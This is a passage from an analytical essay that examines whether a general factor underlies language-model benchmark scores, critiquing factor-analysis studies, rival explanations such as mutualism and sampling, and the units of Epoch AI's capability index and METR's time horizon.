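Test scores correlate positively in all the studies. Those that report the size of the largest factor find it much larger than the rest, except for Burnell and colleagues' study, which had a small sample. The studies differ on how many smaller factors are worth naming, and that number depends on the rule for keeping factors, the tests and the models.

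### How the rule changes the count

Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because a factor below 1 accounts for less variance than a single test does. But the rule doesn't correct for chance. With 44 tests and only 60 models, random numbers alone would produce many eigenvalues above 1, so some of the eight factors may be noise.

Different rules for choosing the number of factors can give different answers on the same data. Zhu also tried the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs how well a statistical model fits the data against how many parameters it uses. It gave four factors where parallel analysis gave one. He attributes the difference to the criterion's tendency to keep factors that account for very little shared variance.

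Parallel analysis can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real group of tests. Suppose a battery has eight academic tests and four tests of office work. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.85, and tests of different kinds at 0.70. The two largest eigenvalues are then 9.56 and 0.94, very close to the ones Zhu observed. With 96 rows of data, the cutoff for a second factor is 1.57, so parallel analysis would keep only one factor even though the battery was built with two groups.

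This affects how to interpret Zhu's main structural result. Four of his benchmarks imitate paid or practical work, including professional tasks and banking procedures. Before looking at the data, he predicted that these "economic" benchmarks would form their own factor once he had adjusted the scores for release date. Parallel analysis again kept one factor, and he reported that the prediction had failed. Given the results from the invented battery, this failure may mean only that any economic ability was not distinct enough for parallel analysis to detect among 96 configurations. Zhu also found that several factors predicted held-out scores somewhat better than a single index did.

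He also extracted three factors regardless of the rule. All four economic benchmarks then loaded mainly on the same factor, at 0.50 or more. But a test of hard command-line programming, which he had classed as scientific coding, loaded on it at 0.82, and a test of broad knowledge at 0.69, so "economic" is not an obvious name for this factor, if it is real.

The number of models also matters, because chance correlations shrink as a sample grows and the cutoffs in parallel analysis fall towards 1. A second factor too small to distinguish from noise in Zhu's sample might easily pass the cutoff in a much larger one. This is probably part of why Kearns kept five factors using the same method, though his tasks were also different.

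### How the choice of tests changes it

A factor can appear only if several tests in the battery depend on it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the test-taker works out which picture completes a grid of patterns. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. A battery with a dozen visual puzzles might therefore have a second factor that the usual battery lacks. This evidence is weak, because with ten models a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.7.

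Averaging tests before the analysis has a less obvious effect. Beaty and colleagues averaged 67 datasets into six domain scores and then looked for factors. Suppose that every pair of datasets correlated at only 0.25. An analysis of all 67 would give a first component with 26% of the variance. If the analyst first averaged them in groups of eleven, the peculiarities of single datasets would largely cancel out, and the averages would correlate at

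(11 × 0.25) / (1 + 10 × 0.25) = 0.79

The first component of six such averages would explain 82% of the variance, close to the 81.5% that Beaty and colleagues found. The 82% comes from hypothetical figures, and their datasets may correlate more strongly. But the 81.5% describes broad domain averages, and it does not show that a model's score on one humour test is a good predictor of its score on one storytelling test.

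The c factor may also overlap with the general factor in ordinary test batteries. Models' overall creativity scores correlated at 0.55 with their scores on reasoning puzzles in scrambled alphabets, and at 0.62 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Beaty and colleagues conclude that creativity is related to reasoning and knowledge but separable from them. Correlations of this size fit that conclusion, but noise in the tests would also keep them below 1.

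### How the choice of models changes it

The same tests can produce a strong factor in one group of models and a weak one in another. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and something specific to the test, and the specific part has a variance of 1. In a mixed group of old and new models, general ability might have a variance of 4. Any two tests then correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the first component of twelve tests explains 82% of the variance. If we remove the weakest and strongest models until the standard deviation of general ability halves, its variance falls to 1. The correlation then drops to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the component explains 54%, even though the remaining models have not changed.

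The figure is 75% or 79% for language models and 40% to 60% for people, but it is risky to conclude from this that the models' abilities are more unified. Leaderboards often list small, cheap models next to the best ones, and this wide range of ability would raise the figure by itself.

Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in their internal tests, and the set of available models changes much faster than human abilities do. Analysts also have to decide what counts as one model. When Zhu used one row per underlying model instead of one per configuration, the first factor's share of the common variance in his three-factor analysis rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

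### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor has already peaked. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, although more than half of the possible scores are missing. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, the first component explained 90% of the variance. When he analysed shorter periods, the share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% for those released in the following six months. For models released from September 2024 onwards, it was 64% on a set of four benchmarks. He argues that the share fell because developers, who had at first all relied on larger models and more data, began to specialise.

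Some of his counts are inconsistent. At one point the paper gives 28 pairs for a battery of six benchmarks, but six form only 15 pairs, and 28 is the count for eight. At another it gives 15 pairs for a battery of five, which form only 10. These slips do not affect the finding that all the correlations he calculated were positive, though the weakest, between a coding test and a hard knowledge test, was only 0.04.

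The 64% is a bigger problem because it comes from only four models. Krakauer's own parallel analysis shows that with seven models and four benchmarks, random numbers give a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty. With four models they would do so more often. The figure is therefore no evidence that the general factor has weakened, and it would be poor evidence that these four models had one. Krakauer acknowledges that he cannot confirm a second factor, and parallel analysis did not support one in any of the groups large enough to test.

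The fall from 92% to 77% is more credible because a single factor passed the test in both periods, but each figure still comes from only seven models. Higher scores could also explain the fall, even if the models were no more specialised than before. Average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, and when many models approach full marks on a benchmark, the differences between them shrink. This could weaken the correlations, as in the example of the narrower group.

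Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the scores and finds that the remaining correlations among the five benchmarks average −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but the subtraction would produce nearly this number whatever the models were like. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so after the subtraction each model's five scores add up to roughly zero, and a model above zero on some tests has to be below zero on others. For p equally weighted tests with equal leftover variance, the average remaining correlation is −1/(p − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests. The negative average therefore does not show a trade-off, though individual pairs may still be informative, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, which remained positively correlated (0.59).

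### What a dominant factor leaves open

When one factor dominates, the tests in a battery are largely redundant for telling apart the models tested. Someone who has seen a model's results on several of the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed will usually learn less from the next one than from the first. This supports the first half of step 2, that capabilities vary together from model to model. Factor analysis cannot show whether a general capability is the reason. As Zhu points out, several capabilities that improve together over time could produce equally strong correlations.

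The factor also describes differences between models and does not directly describe how any one of them works. Nearly every question in these batteries requires reading English, but if all the models read it equally well, this ability contributes nothing to the factor, because only abilities that vary between models can produce a correlation.

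## Rival explanations of the general factor

Step 3 of the inference treats the general factor as the cause of the scores. Psychologists have long disagreed about this step for human intelligence, and Krakauer takes two terms from their dispute. Psychometric g is the first component calculated from a table of test scores. Psychological g is a capacity inside the test-taker that would explain why the scores correlate, if it exists.

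*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains that a factor can be a cause of the measurements or only a summary of them. If researchers put several mediocre thermometers in many places and analyse the readings, they will find one factor, temperature, which caused the readings. An economic index also summarises many correlated numbers, but it doesn't make any company succeed.

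There are at least four explanations of the general factor in language models, and all of them can produce correlations like the real ones.

### One ability, or many that improve together

According to the single-ability explanation, the factor reflects one ability that models have in different amounts. Every test depends on this ability to some degree, and anything else that affects a score is specific to that test. If a model's ability increases, all its scores should rise in proportion to the tests' loadings on the factor, and its performance should also improve on any untested task that uses the ability.

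The parallel-improvement explanation is that models have many separate abilities, which developers improve at the same time. If twelve tests measure unrelated abilities and release date explains half the variance on each, every test correlates with release date at √0.5, or about 0.71. Because the tests have nothing else in common, any two of them correlate at √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is then 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5, so one component explains 6.5/12, or 54%, of the variance.

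An analyst would see a clear general factor in these scores. If she subtracted the average for models of the same date from each score, the correlations would fall to zero, apart from chance, and the factor would disappear. An ability that no developer worked on would not have improved.

### Many small components

Spearman's evidence for general intelligence was that the correlations between tests formed a regular pattern, which he called a hierarchy. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that this pattern could arise without a general factor if each test draws on many small components and different tests share some of them.

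Suppose two tests each add up a random 80% of the same 1,000 unrelated components, and each component has a variance of 1. Scores on each test then have a variance of 800. On average, the tests share 0.8 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 640 components, which gives a correlation of 640/800 = 0.8. No single ability produces this correlation, and each component accounts for at most 1/800 of the variance on either test.

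If one test draws on a share p of the pool and another on a share q, they correlate at √p × √q. A single factor with loadings of √p and √q would produce the same correlation. For example, tests that use 90% and 40% of the pool correlate at 0.6, and so do tests with loadings of 0.95 and 0.63 on one general ability. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two explanations.

In a language model, the components might include keeping track of a quantity, recalling a fact and checking an intermediate result. A component that all models have equally, such as the ability to read English, would contribute nothing to the correlations. This weakens Krakauer's suggestion that the models' common architecture might be the mechanism behind them.

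Critics of the sampling explanation have pointed out that some very narrow tests of people have high loadings on g, even though a narrow test should use few components. They also note that some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these observations are robust, and find the sampling explanation hard to dismiss because nobody seems able to build a test that measures only one thing.

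### Abilities that help each other grow

According to the mutualism explanation, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) proposed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as they develop. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out more words from context. The mathematics comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

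dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. The number Mᵢⱼ describes how much ability j helps ability i. The first term is growth that slows down near the limit, and the second is the help from other abilities. Once growth stops, the left side is zero and the equation simplifies to

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

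Each ability's final level is its own limit plus the help it received from the others, so the final levels correlate even if the limits are unrelated. With two abilities and limits of equal variance, the strength of that help, M, has to be 0.5 to give a correlation of 0.8. With twelve abilities that all help one another equally, an M of 1/13, or about 0.08, is enough to give a correlation of 0.8 between every pair. A single factor with equal loadings would produce the same table of correlations.

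Testing the same people more than once can distinguish mutualism from the theory of a single general ability. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about 18 months apart. People with higher vocabulary scores gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. Of the theories they tested, only mutualism predicts this.

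Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. Their simulation indicated that data of this kind would almost certainly have favoured a rival theory if that theory had been true. For a language model, the corresponding data would be its scores at many points during training, which an ordinary leaderboard doesn't contain.

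### Deep and contingent worlds

In AI, the debate has mostly been over whether models have a single underlying ability or developers improve many abilities in parallel. Epoch AI's essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes these as two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well models do at superficially unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is increase it. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes completely separate work to improve, and developers do all of this work because customers want models with many capabilities.

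AlphaGo played Go at a superhuman level but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict web text, but they still outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks.

The essay applies principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance, and its main weights were all positive and of similar size. The second was barely larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights on agentic tasks, in which a model operates a computer or other software over many steps, and negative weights on video, visual puzzles and the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

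The essay's author counts "Claudiness" as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. The evidence may be even weaker than that. Many scores were missing, and the analysis filled each gap using the five most similar models. If the models most similar to a Claude model were usually other Claude models, this step would have made Claude models look more alike than they are.

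A second component would also contradict only the strictest form of the deep world, in which developers can improve only the one general ability. A strong general ability with some room for specialisation would produce the same two components. The essay suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence for the contingent world, but training on such data could still bring broad gains.

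Epoch AI returned to the question in August 2026 and proposed one concrete candidate for the general factor, the length over which a model can keep reasoning coherently. This would give the single-ability explanation a specific cause, which researchers could test by measuring that length separately and checking whether it predicts the scores. Psychologists still do not agree on such a cause for g after a century of research.

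### Removing size and release date

The factor in the twelve-test example disappeared after an adjustment for release date, and researchers have tried similar adjustments on real scores. If tests correlate at r and some variable explains a share q of the variance on each, the correlation left after adjustment is

(r − q)/(1 − q)

In the example, r and q are both 0.5, so nothing is left.

Kearns adjusted for size, measured in parameters, across 4,395 open models and 19 tasks. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its size, then correlated the prediction errors between tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The formula predicts roughly this fall if size explains 31% of the variance on a typical task, which is consistent with the 12% to 52% that the curves explained. Size therefore accounts for part of the correlation, but a model that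 scores above or below what its size predicts on one task still tends to do so on others.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best understood as a proxy for scale. He built a statistical model that lets size influence the abilities and uses an S-shaped relation between ability and score instead of a straight line. In this model, the dominant factor, which had accounted for 72% of the shared variance, split into factors accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. But when he kept the S-shaped relation and left out size, the three main factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). The S-shaped relation therefore seems to have caused the split, and this comparison provides little evidence about scale. Kearns also warns that his data cannot support claims about causes.

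Zhu adjusted for release date among leading commercial models, whose developers mostly keep parameter counts secret. Release date explained about half the variance in scores on the first factor. When he removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, the factor's share of the common variance in a three-factor analysis fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no drop. The drop was larger, at 24.1 points, when he used one row per underlying model.

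Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret. If newer or larger models have more of a single ability, adjusting for date or size removes some of that ability from the data. Similarly, adjusting the readings of ten thermometers in a garden for the hour of the day would shrink their correlations, even though temperature caused all the readings. Zhu accepts that his adjustment removes real progress along with any trend unrelated to ability.

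The correlation that remains after adjustment is more informative. If all developers improved every ability at the same pace, there would be no correlation left among models of the same date, but Zhu's data still have a dominant factor after this comparison. Parallel improvement can also explain this factor if some developers spend more than others on every ability. Kearns' adjustment for size does not rule this out, because two models with the same number of parameters can have had very different amounts of training.

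### Preparing for the test

Developers can also raise many scores at once by preparing models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, for example by adding question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the actual test questions, which is cheating.

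To see how much it matters, they tested 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Among models pretrained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero.

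They also created such a lead on purpose by training copies of the older models on practice material. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. The difference disappeared after both groups were trained further on practice material.

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the evaluator checked which answer text a model gave the highest probability, but they did when the same questions listed lettered options. Familiarity with lettered options is a good candidate for one of Thomson's components, since it is a small skill that many benchmarks require but has little to do with their subjects.

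### Giving every model the same preparation

If unequal preparation caused the general factor, equal preparation should weaken it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found the opposite in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They tested 61 open models on 24 benchmarks that come with training examples, fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's examples before testing it on that benchmark. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They say this procedure measures a model's "potential", as distinct from its performance as released.

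They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and for models in the Qwen family alone from 74% to 93%. The score matrix was then close to rank one, meaning that a single number per model nearly reproduces the differences between models on every test.

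These results count against the idea that test preparation produces the general factor, and suggest that the consistency comes from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted fresh text from Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and scientific papers. For models that had only been pretrained, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards (average τ = 0.78). For models already tuned to follow instructions, the agreement was much weaker (average τ = 0.51).

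Equal preparation would remove evidence of separate abilities, so results obtained that way do not by themselves show that uneven preparation had been hiding a single underlying ability. Suppose one developer has trained its model heavily in mathematics and another has done the same in medicine. If both models get a mathematics course before the mathematics test and a medical course before the medical test, much of the difference between them may disappear from the results. That difference was real, and it would matter to a hospital using the models as released.

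If all 24 tests correlate equally, a first component that explains 70% of the variance implies a correlation of 0.69 between any two tests, and one that explains 86% implies 0.85. Fine-tuning could have caused this increase in correlation by removing about five-eighths of the variance specific to each test, without changing what the tests share.

The shared part may not be a single ability either. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and their scores on the first component rose with pretraining computation. Twenty-four separate abilities that all grew with computation would also give a matrix close to rank one, as would a pool of components or a set of abilities that strengthen each other. In a 2025 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the first component could be model scale, general capability or something else. In the final version they are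 more definite that one factor dominates, but they still don't identify it.

Equal preparation is also hard to define. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They therefore tried reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions. The model first practised on one question with a known answer. It then answered each of the others many times and was rewarded when an answer matched its own most common one.

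This treatment nearly eliminated the average 27-point lead that specialised reasoning models had held over the general mathematics model they came from. However, a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept a consistent advantage. At least by this measure, then, some differences that developers create after pretraining reflect more than familiarity with the test.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

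More leaderboards would do little to show which of the four explanations is right, because all four can account for the same correlations. They make different predictions about what happens when someone changes a model, and about how models perform on tasks that developers have neglected.

| Explanation | After training on one narrow skill | On a task no developer prepared for |
|---|---|---|
| Single ability | Other scores rise only if the general ability does, and then always in the same proportions | Models with more of the ability do better, if the task uses it |
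| Parallel improvement | Other scores stay the same | Models do not improve from one generation to the next |
| Sampling | Other scores rise according to how many of the improved components they use | Models improve if the task uses components that have improved |
| Mutualism | Other abilities gain later, while they are still developing | Models improve if other abilities help this one to develop |

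Researchers have an advantage here over psychologists, because they can copy a model and train each copy differently. Suppose they train one copy on geometry and another on legal contracts, and both improve on several other tests. If a single ability is responsible, the gains on those other tests should be in the same proportions for both copies. If the tests share components, the pattern of gains should depend on which skill was trained. To detect mutualism, researchers would have to test the copies repeatedly during training and see whether one ability's level predicts another's later growth. They could also intervene inside a model, as Kearns recommends. Disabling a small component should lower scores only on the tests that use it, while damaging a single general ability should lower scores on all of them.

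More than one of these explanations can also be true. Van der Maas and colleagues think that a general ability, shared components and mutual help may all contribute to the correlations in people. In language models, developers' habit of improving everything at once could easily add to any of these. Training experiments would then measure how much each contributes, and the amounts might differ between groups of models.

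The essay on Claudiness proposes using an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data as the neglected task, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders cannot tell which tasks are unusual while developers keep their training data secret. Benchmarks where the best models do badly may also attract more attention, which would make exceptions to the general factor look more common than they are. Researchers could avoid the first problem by using models with public training data, and the second by choosing the tasks before seeing any scores.

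## What a combined index measures, and in what units

People can use a combined index to rank models without knowing what causes the general factor. They often also want to know whether progress is speeding up, or whether one release was a bigger advance than another, and for that they need a scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement. Epoch AI has published the formula and code for its Epoch Capabilities Index, so outsiders can check where its units come from.

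### How the index links tests that few models share

Most benchmarks are informative for only a short time, because models score near zero at first and near 100% soon afterwards. An old model and a new one may therefore have no useful test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared such models indirectly, through other models that had taken several of the tests. Their formula is

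score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter formula of item response theory, with its logistic curve σ, applied to whole benchmarks because results on individual questions are often unavailable. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A steep benchmark separates models well, but only within a narrow range.

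Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark, a new model took only a hard one, and each scored 50%. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's capability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard benchmark's. The hard benchmark is therefore 3 units more difficult than the easy one, and the new model is 3 units more capable than the old one, although the two models share no test.

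The researchers did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of all the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the real scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variance on average. The predictions were too low for some Claude models on a coding benchmark and too high for several on a benchmark that uses images, which is the specialisation that Epoch AI called Claudiness.

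The data do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave every prediction unchanged. Ho and colleagues set both using WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models were improving by about 0.55 a year.

The current index uses the same curve with a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 points and GPT-5 gets 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fitting procedure is now Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best estimate. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that it included seven new ones. Among models released by the end of that month, Claude Fable 5 scored highest,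 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

### How the choice of curve sets the distances

Three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. To find how far each is from the benchmark's difficulty, we run the logistic curve backwards:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

The answers are −0.99, 0 and 1.99, so the upper gap is twice the lower one.

The complementary log-log curve is another S-shaped curve that statisticians use for percentages. Its formula is score = 1 − exp(−exp(C − D)), and it approaches 100% faster than it leaves 0%. Applying the formula in reverse to the three models' scores gives −1.16, −0.37 and 0.75, so the upper gap is only about 1.4 times the lower one. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% gives a third ratio.

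| Curve | Gap from 27% to 50% | Gap from 50% to 88% | Upper gap divided by lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Straight line with limits | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |

The models keep the same order on every curve, but the gaps between them change, and the three scores are not enough to determine which curve is right. More data may not help much either. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with the straight line, the fit was almost the same (R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the line). Chess rating systems had better evidence for switching from a normal curve to a logistic one, because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted, as Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability*, an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum. Benchmark results near 0% and 100%, where the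 curves differ most, are too noisy to choose between the curves in this way.

An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences also stand for equal amounts. Epoch AI's change of scale, which moved GPT-5 from 2.65 to 150, kept the relative sizes of the gaps the same, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. Changing the curve does affect them, because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Calling one model twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero, and Epoch AI does not claim to have such a scale.

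### Lewis's argument against equal units

Lewis argues that no current measure of AI capability is an interval scale. He considers the choice between the logistic curve and its usual alternatives a fairly minor problem. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a graph of ranks over time looks much like a graph of the index.

Lewis mainly objects to the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. On a logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. The index depends on this being true for chess puzzles, science questions and software tasks alike, and he sees no reason why it should be. If the shape of the curve can differ between benchmarks, the scores determine only the order of the models.

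If every benchmark had the same slope, a given gain in capability would multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor on every test. In the current index, the slopes are 0.08 for WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, so a ten-point gain multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

But even with equal slopes, the index would be in units of success at benchmark questions. If one pupil gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first has 2.25 times the odds of a correct answer, but nobody would say the first is 2.25 times as good at mathematics. Lewis compares the situation to early thermometers. Neither mercury nor alcohol expands evenly as it warms, so scales based on the two liquids disagree, and a better scale came only as theory and instruments improved together. He thinks AI may be at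 a similar stage, though he is not confident that a comparable theory will arrive.

### How a change in the tests can look like faster progress

Lewis also points out that designers build new benchmarks around current models, because a test is useful only if it can tell current and near-future models apart. This matters more because the index estimates the models and the benchmarks together, from the same scores, rather than measuring models with a fixed instrument.

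If capability rises steadily but new benchmarks have steeper slopes than old ones, scores will rise faster on the new ones. The formula can correct for this by estimating the slopes, but the correction relies on the shared curve. Lewis found that the slopes of benchmarks released since the start of 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks, or about twice as steep without the penalty for extreme values.

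The subject matter also changed. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Developers were training these same skills in their new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A combined index can rise faster when developers have only shifted their effort from one ability to another, if test designers shift their attention too. Suppose models have two abilities, knowledge and reasoning, and each improves by 1 unit a year. An index that weights them equally rises by 1 a year. Developers then switch all their effort to reasoning, which now improves by 2 units a year while knowledge does not improve. The equally weighted index would still rise by 1 a year. But if designers have made three quarters of the tests about reasoning, the index rises by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 a year, and progress seems to have sped up by half.

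Whether that would be a mistake depends on what the index is for. The heavier weight may be appropriate if reasoning matters more for the work people now want models to do. But the index would then measure something different from before, so comparing the two rates would not show that one fixed capability had accelerated.

Epoch AI reports that the best score on the real index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Lewis suggests that the new tests explain part of the difference, but he calls his evidence far from conclusive. The formula may have estimated the new tests' steeper slopes correctly and adjusted the capabilities as it should. The slopes of older tests may also look shallow only because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the top on them.

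### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with more familiar units. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The formula is

P(success) = σ(α(ln h − ln t))

where t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The curve is the same as in the Epoch index, with ln h in place of capability and ln t in place of difficulty. The advantage of METR's method is that difficulty comes from timing people, so nobody has to infer it from the models' own scores.

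Graphs of the time horizon curve steeply upwards, while the Epoch index has risen in something closer to a straight line. Lewis argues that they are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. Ho and colleagues found that the relation between them was roughly

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

so the horizon doubles whenever capability rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or about 0.19 units. That is about 4.5 points on the current scale, close to the 5 points per doubling that Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives for the time when the index was launched.

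Claude Opus 4.6 looks like a much bigger advance when measured by its time horizon than by the Epoch index. Its horizon is 719 minutes, up from 293 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, while its score on the Epoch index is 155, up from 150. If minutes were equal units of capability, the gain of 426 minutes would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd and concludes that the horizon cannot be proportional to capability.

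He suggests that the steep curve may come from the way people work. The time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and a less able person takes several times as long as a more able one. METR found that its own engineers completed maintenance tasks on METR's code about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to do the same tasks. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours only for people of a certain skill.

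Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, had viewed time horizons more favourably. She thought most benchmark scores were unfit for judging the speed of progress because designers choose the mix of tasks, but she trusted measures that estimate a real-world quantity. Both authors have a point. An hour of human work is a real quantity that an employer may care about directly, but each extra hour does not necessarily represent the same increase in ability.

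According to Lewis, METR has repeatedly warned that results on its fairly tidy tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity do not carry over straightforwardly to other work. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* also criticises the measure for its very wide confidence intervals and its shortage of long tasks, which matter most for the best models.

### Why agreement between the scales may not be independent confirmation

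Ho and colleagues fitted the relation between the combined capability index and the logarithm of time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both measures, then tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variance (R²) in the test models, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. The combined index therefore predicts time horizons better than a typical single benchmark does.

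This is good evidence that the two scales rank models similarly, though they would correlate to some extent anyway because newer models score higher on both. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a harder test.

Both scales also show faster progress from 2024, but this agreement is less convincing because both scales could have the same fault. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year until spring 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. METR had found that the time for the horizon to double might have fallen from seven months to four, which would make progress 1.75 times as fast.

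Lewis thinks the mix of tasks in METR's test may make models seem to improve faster over time. About a quarter of the tasks are single, short software actions, and most of the others are longer and have many steps. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its score on one-step tasks rises by 5 points, but its score on tasks that need ten such steps in a row rises by 25 points, from 0.9¹⁰ = 35% to 0.95¹⁰ = 60%. Progress would therefore seem to speed up once models had solved most of the short tasks and started to succeed at long ones. Lewis observed that METR's raw scores began to rise faster at about 25%, close to the score a model would get by solving only the short tasks.

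Another oddity supports his view that the two kinds of task do not fit one curve. If we change the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed, its time horizon falls by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

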